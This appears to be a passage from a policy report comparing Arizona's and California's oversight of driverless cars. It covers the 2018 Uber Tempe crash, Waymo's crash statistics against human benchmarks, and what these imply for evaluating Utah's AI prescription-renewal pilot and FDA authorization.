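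The bar will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The rules require Waymo to submit data showing how it corrected them, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but they don't specify how much data is enough. Miles would be a poor measure, because a car could cover thousands of freeway miles without meeting a closure. The DMV could instead require Waymo's cars to pass a set number of closures with a test driver aboard. If they passed 1,000 without trying to enter one, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% per closure. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a week could still make a mistake about once every three weeks, so the DMV might reasonably ask for several thousand.

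## Arizona's permissive rules for driverless cars

Arizona lets companies run driverless cars without the permit stages, test mileage or monthly reports that California requires. Its rules have no end date and weren't designed for evaluation, so they aren't a pilot like Utah's. They are useful for comparison because companies have run driverless cars there for years under few state requirements.

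Governor Doug Ducey began this policy with an executive order in August 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, the order told state agencies to support self-driving cars and required a licensed person to monitor each car. Ducey's office later said that this person had to be behind the wheel, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the person could be outside the car. Under either interpretation, companies did not have to apply to the state.

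The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee of nine state officials. ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018) reports that the committee first met in August 2016, for 42 minutes, and again that October, when it kept no minutes. It had not met again by the spring of 2018. The governor's office replied that the committee had fulfilled its purpose, which was to advise on how to advance testing. Despite the committee's name, that is a fair description of its job. Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology* reports that one member, a deputy director at the state's transportation department, said the members were looking for regulations to remove.

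### What a company has to file

On March 1, 2018, Ducey issued a second order that covered cars with nobody inside. It required companies to submit a written statement within 60 days of starting tests, so the cars could be on the road before the state received it. The transportation department had no process for checking whether the statement was true.

In 2021 the legislature put much of this order into law. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company must now file two documents before it runs a car without a driver:

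- a plan explaining how police and other emergency workers should deal with the car
- a statement acknowledging that the car meets any federal standards that apply, can obey traffic laws, will reach a safe state such as a stop if its system fails, and is properly registered and insured.

A company that keeps a licensed driver in the car files neither document.

The statute doesn't require reports of miles driven, crashes, near misses, takeovers by test drivers or software changes. Ordinary accident-reporting rules still apply, so the police will have records of some crashes.

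The Arizona Senate's *SB 1417* (2026) would have filled most of these gaps. It would have required quarterly reports of miles, collisions and near misses, and notice of major software updates within ten days. It would also have gone further than California by requiring cars to record data from after a collision as well as before it. The last action BillTrack50 listed was a second reading in January, and the bill almost certainly died with other unfinished bills when the legislature adjourned in June.

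The state's power to intervene is also narrow. According to Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), the transportation department can restrict a car for safety reasons only if the car "is not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people. That wording fits worn brakes better than software that steers a mechanically sound car into a construction zone. The department must first ask the company for information, consider the answer, and give the company time to certify that it has fixed the problem. The statute lets the department act immediately if a company hasn't filed its documents, but not if a car is dangerous.

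### Uber's move from San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber was testing 16 self-driving cars in San Francisco and refused to apply for California's testing permit. The California DMV revoked the cars' registrations, according to a news article carried by techyes. The permit cost little, but it would have required Uber to report its crashes and disengagements.

Uber took its cars to Arizona. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) welcomed the company, advertised that the state had "no special permits or licensing required", and expressed hope that more companies would follow. By February 2017, people in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, could hail a self-driving Uber with two engineers in the front seats. A year later, the company had 40 test cars and 254 vehicle operators based there.

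### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
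|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It finds that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
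| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

The system detected Herzberg in time but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

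Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system would only slow the car gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The car had enough room to stop when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet away. Uber's design limited deceleration to 7 meters per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 meters per second cubed. Within those limits, a car going 44 mph travels about 25 meters while the braking builds up and another 16 before it stops, or roughly 135 feet in total.

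The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system working. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those results come from the manufacturer and assume the sensors worked perfectly.

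### The operator and the company

The operator was supposed to make up for the system's faults, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked down six seconds before the crash and back at the road about one second before it. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road.

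The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The physicians who review Doctronic's renewals face a similar risk.

Uber had made this more likely. In the fall of 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Even so, it seldom reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at operators, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's footage. Uber's self-driving division also had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

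The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor safety practices contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". It recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review each application before granting a permit.

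A review like that could have found problems that driving more miles did not reveal. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, more than ten times what California now requires before a light vehicle can begin driverless testing. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, yet the system had no way to predict that a pedestrian would do so. A reviewer could have learned this by asking how the system handled such pedestrians.

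I'm less sure that California's rules at the time would have prevented the crash. Uber was testing in San Francisco again by March 2018, and all of its cars of this model used the same system, so California's permit process had not kept that system off the road. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well different states' rules work.

### What changed after the crash

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In a letter quoted in Korosec (2018), *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, so the suspension mainly kept it from restarting in Arizona. Other companies could continue under the same rules.

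The Tempe crash changed the rules more in Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested. The state's transportation department issued guidance in July 2018 and told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. Companies that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. The process was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the department asked each of them for more information or clarification.

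Arizona's 2021 law did not adopt the two recommendations the NTSB made to the state. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks its recommendation to Uber as closed, but does not mark the two to Arizona as closed. A company can still test there with one operator in the car and no safety plan on file, as Uber did.

### The case for starting early

The best argument for Arizona's approach is that some problems appear only when a service is operating. Passengers leave doors open, police officers wave cars through red lights, and delivery trucks block lanes in ways a company may not think to simulate. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, every year of delay also means more road deaths. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market advocacy group, adds that companies benefit from knowing exactly when the state may restrict them. It counted 13 companies with permission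 to test or operate in Arizona.

Waymo's history supports this argument. Members of the public began riding in its test vehicles around Phoenix in April 2017, and it opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. It could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, so it first had nearly three years in Phoenix to learn how to run a paid driverless service.

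California's rules don't fully explain why Waymo went driverless later there than in Arizona. Waymo received a California permit for driverless testing in October 2018 but still hadn't begun that testing more than a year later, according to the NTSB. Phoenix has wide roads and dry weather, so Waymo would probably have started there even if both states had the same rules. Arizona's rules may have saved it a year or two, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell how much.

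The companies also held most of the information from testing. For nearly six years after Ducey's first order, neither Arizona nor the federal government required regular crash reports on self-driving cars. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode across all its test cities. In most of them, another driver hit the Uber car. The NTSB could list these incidents because it had Uber's records, but Arizona had never required the company to report them.

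Most of the public evidence since then has come from two other sources, a federal crash-reporting order and Waymo's voluntary disclosures. The order, issued in 2021, covers Arizona but doesn't collect mileage. Waymo has published mileage since October 2020, when it released figures on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix.

The results may well be good. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports on a study that found robotaxis had their largest safety advantage over human drivers in Phoenix. Arizona let companies build up that record, but it also let them decide how much of it to publish, and a company whose cars were doing badly would have had good reason to publish less.

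### Arizona and California compared

| | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment | Waymo's public driverless service from October 2020 | Waymo's paid driverless rides in San Francisco from August 2023 |
| Data produced for the state | No regular safety reports | Crash reports, and monthly reports on miles and failures during testing |
| Ability to detect trouble | Police reports, complaints and news | The same, plus company reports, police notices and demands for video |
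| Response after harm | Uber suspended after 8 days in 2018; slower procedure since 2021 | Cruise suspended after 22 days in 2023; immediate restrictions possible |

Arizona is ahead on speed, and California on data. Even California's flawed disengagement reports gave the state mileage, which Arizona never had.

California is better able than Arizona to detect problems with driverless cars, but by less than its rules suggest. California learned about the worst part of the Cruise crash from another agency, and Arizona could have learned of a similar crash the same way. California's advantage is greater for faults that haven't hurt anyone yet. Its DMV could bar Waymo from freeways over such faults, whereas Arizona's department would have had to argue that the cars were in unsafe mechanical condition to do the same.

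Arizona acted faster after the Tempe crash than California did after the Cruise crash, but the facts in Tempe were easier to establish because a pedestrian had died and the police had video. Today Arizona would probably be slower, because its department must give the company a chance to certify a fix before restricting the car. If the department does suspend a car, it must lift the suspension once the company files the certification, whereas California's DMV must be satisfied before it lifts one.

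### Why the outcomes can't settle the argument

Comparing crash rates in the two states doesn't by itself show the effect of their rules, because companies choose where to drive, and different kinds of companies may choose each state.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the only two companies are a careful one with 2 crashes per million miles and a careless one with 6, whatever the state's rules. If the careful company drives 80% of the miles in California and the careless one drives 80% of the miles in Arizona, California's rate will be 2.8 and Arizona's 5.2. Arizona would look nearly twice as dangerous even though its rules had no effect on either company. Arizona could also look misleadingly safe if companies use California for early testing and Arizona for their most mature cars.

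One state's decisions can also affect safety in another. After California's ban, Waymo paused freeway driving in Phoenix too, so Arizona's roads may have become safer because of a decision by California's regulator, based partly on powers that Arizona's regulator lacks. If Phoenix's freeway record improves as a result, that would not be evidence in favor of Arizona's rules.

Competition between states may weaken the rules, because a state that requires more data risks losing companies to one that doesn't. Uber's move to Arizona shows this can happen, but its return to San Francisco suggests that a large market can keep companies despite stricter rules. California had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver by January 2019. Arizona could probably require mileage and crash reports without losing many companies, especially those that already report the same data in California.

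An evaluator could also use those reports to make a better comparison, by following one company's cars, running the same software on similar roads in both states, and checking whether crashes or road blockages changed after one state changed its rules. This would remove much of the difference between companies, but it would miss any effect the rules had on which companies entered the state. Arizona would need to know how many miles each company drives, on which kinds of roads and with which software.

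## What the driverless crash record shows

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. Comparing deaths takes far more driving because they are much rarer. The standard estimate of how much comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They took the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate was no higher.

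The calculation uses the rule of three, with miles in place of renewals. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, cars with that death rate have a 5% chance of driving 3/F miles without one. At the human rate of F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, 3/F is about 275 million miles. A company whose cars drove that far without a death could claim with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

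That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test driving before release. Measuring more common events takes much less driving. Police and hospitals record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

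In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who later reworked the problem objected that the calculation considers only a car's accident-free miles. Engineers have reasons to trust a design before it goes on the road, and the researcher preferred to ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. This approach is more realistic, but it helps regulators only if they can check the engineers' reasons.

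### From 7 million miles to 271 million

By October 2023 Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 55% fewer crashes reported to police, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A second peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types.

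Waymo now updates its results on a public web page, *Safety Impact*. The table also draws on the company's announcement at 170 million miles and its June announcement (Waymo, 2026).

| Driverless miles | Through | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% fewer | Not compared |
| About 170 million | December 2025 | 82% fewer | 92% fewer |
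| More than 220 million | March 2026 | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The last three rows cover many of the same miles, so their agreement isn't surprising. The agreement between the 2023 and 2026 results is more impressive, because the miles in the 2023 study make up less than 3% of today's total.

Waymo's remaining crashes differ in type from those of human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half the expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

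### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo's crash data come from the reports it files under the federal crash-reporting order, which until 2025 covered damage as minor as a scratched bumper. Human crash rates come mainly from police records, which leave out about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Comparing the two directly would make the driverless cars look much worse than they are.

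The Waymo researchers dealt with this partly by choosing outcomes that get recorded whether Waymo or a human is driving. Minor damage is a poor choice because estimates of the human rate vary widely. For San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues had one human benchmark of 10.5 damaging crashes per million miles, from adjusted police records, and another of 64.9, from ride-hail cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Waymo could look dangerous or very safe depending on which they used. Injuries and airbag deployments are harder to overlook, so the later comparisons focus on them.

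They also matched the roads by limiting the human figures to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. The current version goes further, weighting each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. In an invented example, people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown, so their citywide rate is 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. The adjustment makes Waymo look better, but leaving it out would penalize the company for driving where crashes are more common.

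The last step corrects for injury crashes that people don't report. If police hear about only 68% of them, the true human rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or about 47% higher. This correction relies on a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that underreporting may vary between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, and the researchers did not correct that figure.

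### What the record shows about injuries and deaths

The percentages and differences that Waymo publishes imply the approximate counts below. The 95% intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
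| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

In 2023, the 80% reduction in injury crashes was based on about 4 crashes where human drivers would have had 20, so the confidence interval ran from roughly 49% to 95%. Chance now accounts for very little of the uncertainty, so any large error would have to come from the human benchmark or the crash reports.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles. At the 2013 national rate, about 3 people would have died over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles. A single death would raise the 95% upper bound to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

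The serious-injury figures are reassuring about deaths, since fatal crashes usually resemble those that cause serious injuries. But they aren't conclusive, because a driverless car could have a rare fault that kills without first causing many lesser injuries. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

### Checks by people outside Waymo

Seven Waymo employees wrote the 2023 study. The company replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the miles and crashes behind its results. To fake the 82% reduction, it would have had to hide about 840 injury crashes, most of which would have involved another driver, a cyclist or a pedestrian who could complain. Cruise's omissions show that a company may withhold an important fact about one crash, but hiding hundreds of crashes would be much harder.

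The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) hand-reviewed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of 736 crashes met that standard.

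According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (interval about 60% to 76%). IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own result.

The study isn't fully independent, since Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports. But the company would have had to report about three times its true mileage to show a 68% reduction if there were none. The wording of the reports is a more realistic concern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to classify crashes from the companies' written accounts. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only 7 of them. At least 20 of 112 accounts of crashes in which an airbag deployed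 didn't mention the airbag. Researchers should therefore rely on the fixed fields in the federal form wherever they can.

Insurance claims provide another check, because the injured party usually starts the claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, so Waymo's newer cars don't fully explain the difference.

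### Empty cars, easy roads and new software

Critics also question whether Waymo's miles are comparable with human drivers' miles, because robotaxis often travel empty between passengers and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Only 28% of the driverless crashes in the analysis caused an injury, against 66% of human crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but empty cars may still account for some of the injuries avoided.

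Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The service in the 2023 study also didn't operate in heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand, while the human benchmark included crashes in those conditions. Matching by city partly corrects for this, because Phoenix drivers seldom see heavy rain either. But snow is rare in every city in the comparison, so the results provide little evidence about driving in it. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages. Late-night driving is riskier for people, so if robotaxis do more of it, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

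The comparison also leaves out freeways, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about the closures and traffic stops that led California to bar Waymo from freeways in November.

Software changes are the most serious of these problems for a regulator. The total combines every version Waymo has used, so it responds slowly when a new version changes the crash rate. Waymo drove about 51 million of its miles between April and June 2026. If a bad update had doubled the injury-crash rate in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

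Waymo argues that safety researchers commonly group versions together, that smaller samples give less certain results, and that it tests each release before using it. But its fleet is now large enough for shorter periods to be informative. At the usual rate, 51 million miles would produce about 34 injury crashes, so a doubling to 68 would be obvious. A state could require a separate figure for each quarter and each major software version.

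### Harm that doesn't involve a crash

In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during the response to a mass shooting in Austin. Such a delay could kill a patient without adding to the crash count. Waymo correctly says its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but they don't include harm to a patient waiting for an ambulance.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that an average can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet might save many drivers' lives while endangering a smaller group, such as road workers or wheelchair users, more than human drivers do. Waymo's figures offer some reassurance, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but they don't distinguish pedestrians on ordinary sidewalks from workers in lane closures.

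Fire departments and ambulance services already record when they leave a station and when they arrive. A city could ask them to note each delay a driverless car causes, then divide the total by the company's miles in the city. It would also need the same count for human drivers, because they block ambulances too.

### From Phoenix to other cities

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a limited scale in Austin in 2024. Its figures now include Atlanta. The table gives injury crashes per million miles through June 2026.

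| City | Waymo miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo had a far lower injury crash rate than human drivers in every city, but the size of the reduction varied. If officials in San Francisco had applied Phoenix's 71% reduction to their human drivers' crash rate, they would have expected Waymo to have 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times its actual rate there. Waymo's Phoenix rate of 0.56 would have been a much better prediction. Human crash rates vary more than threefold between these cities, while Waymo's vary much less.

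Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was less useful for predicting its rate in Los Angeles, which was about 50% higher. Chance does not easily explain a gap that large. A state that relies on results from a city elsewhere should therefore allow for its own results to be noticeably worse.

These figures are also available only in hindsight. In 2023, the reduction in injury crashes was statistically significant in San Francisco and across all locations combined, but not in Phoenix alone, so Los Angeles officials who wanted solid injury evidence from Phoenix before Waymo arrived would have had to wait.

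The IIHS results are less consistent across cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. It probably reflects about two crashes, and one fewer would have put Waymo's rate well below the human rate.

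San Francisco is more puzzling, since it is Waymo's best large city by the company's own figures. Part of the explanation may be that police there seem to record fewer minor crashes. In the human benchmarks that Kusano and colleagues used, about 68% of vehicles in San Francisco's police-reported crashes were in crashes with an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If the police do record fewer minor crashes, the IIHS benchmark for the city leaves out many by human drivers, while the IIHS count for Waymo includes similar ones. Injury crashes are probably the fairer basis for comparing these cities.

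Results carry over much less well from one company to another. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares driverless cars in San Francisco with human-driven Ubers and other benchmarks. Waymo's crash rate over about a million miles was lower than the human benchmark, while Cruise's was significantly higher, both in its pilot and after it deployed its cars, even though the two companies operated under the same state rules. A law that permitted every company because of Waymo's record would therefore have permitted Cruise despite its higher crash rate.

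Nobody can do the IIHS calculation for most of Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues called their own method of reading reports by hand unsustainable.

### Whether prescribing AI could build a similar record

Researchers could judge Waymo's safety because crashes are frequent and easy to notice, the company published its miles, and the police had already recorded how often people crash. For AI prescribing, Doctronic's monthly count of renewals is the equivalent of those miles. But harm from a renewal can easily go unnoticed, whereas a crash leaves a damaged car and usually another person with a reason to complain. Utah would also have to build a benchmark for ordinary care, while the driving researchers could take theirs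 largely from police records.

The AI's effect on harm will probably be smaller too. A driverless car can avoid most crashes, but even a perfect renewal system can't prevent the side effects of a correct prescription. Suppose that 1% of patients suffer serious harm under ordinary care and the AI reduces this by a fifth, to 0.8%. By the standard sample-size formula, a study would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI renewed prescriptions for 1,000 new patients a month, filling its group would take nearly three years, almost the maximum length of a Utah pilot.

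## Using state results for federal rules

A single state's pilot is usually too small to measure rare harm, and a federal rule based on it would also cover patients, clinics and regulators unlike those in the pilot. Applying a result to another population or setting, with adjustment for the differences, is called transport. Transport works only under certain conditions, which a pilot can make easier or harder to check.

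### What has to match

Utah's results could support a national rule on prescription renewals if five things were about the same in the rest of the country. The Doctronic pilot has a problem with each.

| Condition | Problem in the Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|
| Same version of the AI | The agreement doesn't identify a version |
| Same task | The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, so the results say nothing about either |
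| Similar users, or measured differences | Patients volunteered, and the agreement doesn't require a count of those who dropped out |
| Similar backup from professionals | Doctronic's own physicians review every renewal |
| Comparable oversight | State officials meet the company every month |

A pilot site doesn't have to match the rest of the country exactly. If patients elsewhere are older than those in the pilot, an evaluator can adjust for that, provided the pilot recorded ages. Differences that nobody measured are a bigger problem, as they were when Allcott used the first ten Opower sites to predict energy savings at later sites.

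The people who catch an AI's errors are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the software. Suppose the AI wrongly renews 5 dangerous prescriptions per 1,000. In the pilot state, physicians and pharmacists catch 80% of them, so 1 reaches a patient. In a state with no physician review and busier pharmacies, people catch 40%, so 3 reach patients. Harm triples although the AI and the patients are the same. A pilot should therefore report the AI's errors before and after people correct them. A federal agency could then estimate the harm elsewhere from the AI's own error rate and the share of errors it expects people there to catch.

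### Reweighting the harm rate

Weighting is the simplest adjustment. Let wᵢ be group i's share of the target population, and rᵢ the rate of harm that the pilot measured in that group. The predicted rate for the target population is the sum over all the groups:

R = Σ (wᵢ × rᵢ)

Suppose that renewals by the AI lead to serious harm in 0.1% of simple cases and 1% of complex ones. (These rates are invented.) If 10% of the pilot's cases are complex, its overall rate is:

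0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

If 40% of cases nationally are complex, the predicted rate is:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%

An agency that applied the pilot's overall rate to 100,000 renewals would expect 190 serious harms, when the better prediction is 460.

The formula assumes that a complex case elsewhere is as risky as a complex case in the pilot. It also needs a measured rate for every group, so it fails for groups that the pilot excluded. Suppose 10% of the patients under a national rule have recently left the hospital, and the pilot admitted none of them. The other 90% have the same 60–40 split as before, which makes 54% simple cases and 36% complex ones:

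0.54 × 0.1% + 0.36 × 1% + 0.10 × r = 0.414% + 0.10 × r

Nobody knows r, the rate among recently discharged patients. If it is 1%, the national rate is about 0.51%, and if it is 5%, the national rate is about 0.91%. More data on the other patients would not help. The agency can work backwards from the highest national rate it would accept. If that were 0.6%, r could be no higher than about 1.9%. Without evidence that r is that low, the agency should leave recently discharged patients out of the rule or test the AI on them first.

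### The FDA's position on Utah's pilots

The FDA has let the Doctronic pilot run without authorizing the AI. Dinsmore reports that the agency declined to comment on the program, saying the program was outside its regulatory purview. Dinsmore adds that the FDA has deferred to state frameworks in the past. Letting the pilot run does not give Doctronic lasting permission or set a rule that other companies can follow.

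There is a good case that the AI is a medical device and so falls under the FDA's authority. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the AI meets the definition in the FDA's own guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a New England Journal of Medicine article with much the same conclusion. Doctronic still treats the matter as one for the states. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company tries "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

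Under federal drug law, a prescription drug is misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a licensed practitioner's prescription, and Public Citizen says it is unclear whether a machine can be a "practitioner". A physician's name appears on every Doctronic renewal, which may be enough while that physician also reviews the case. It will be less likely to be enough once the AI sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy. The law firm Quarles also asks, in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, whether pharmacies can transfer these prescriptions across state lines.

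The FDA has stayed out of Utah's pilot, so nobody at the agency is checking whether the data would support a national decision. The pilot could run for three years and still not produce the evidence the FDA would want.

### What evidence the FDA would need

A company seeking FDA permission must first state an intended use, such as renewing certain blood-pressure drugs for adults whose condition is stable. It then has three main routes. Clearance, the most common, requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. That would be difficult for a prescribing AI, since Penn LDI says the FDA has yet to authorize any generative AI model. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually involves clinical trials.

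De Novo and premarket approval both require reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. FDA regulations tie effectiveness to "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. Physicians' agreement with the AI would be useful supporting evidence, but it doesn't show that patients got a clinically significant result.

For a renewal AI, a convincing application would probably include:

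- a test of one identified version against answers that independent clinicians worked out from full records
- separate results for each group of drugs and for patients at higher risk
- evidence that patients understand the AI's questions and answer them accurately
- patient outcomes, such as days without medicine or hospital admissions
- a plan for monitoring the AI after release.

The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and it doesn't have to apply again for changes that stay within the plan. This would be a good way to handle the version problem in Utah too.

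The FDA sometimes accepts data from ordinary use, so Utah's records could form part of an application if they were complete enough. Companies can ask the FDA for feedback on a study before they run it. Utah could make asking for this feedback a condition of its next prescribing agreement, at little cost to the state.

### A federal trial of AI for heart patients

The closest thing to a national trial is ADVOCATE, which the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a research funder within the Department of Health and Human Services, announced in January 2026. The program's AI agents would write and modify prescriptions, and a supervisory AI would monitor the agents (American Hospital Association, 2026). The goal is FDA authorization within about three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

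ADVOCATE starts with heart failure partly because the FDA needs a defined intended use, according to its program manager (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2026). The AI might decide over the phone whether a patient is in heart failure and whether to increase a drug, which is much harder than Doctronic's task. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes researchers' warnings about using AI for drugs that need frequent dose changes and for patients whose condition can change rapidly. Both warnings apply to many heart failure patients, so good results on renewals in Utah would be weak evidence for ADVOCATE.

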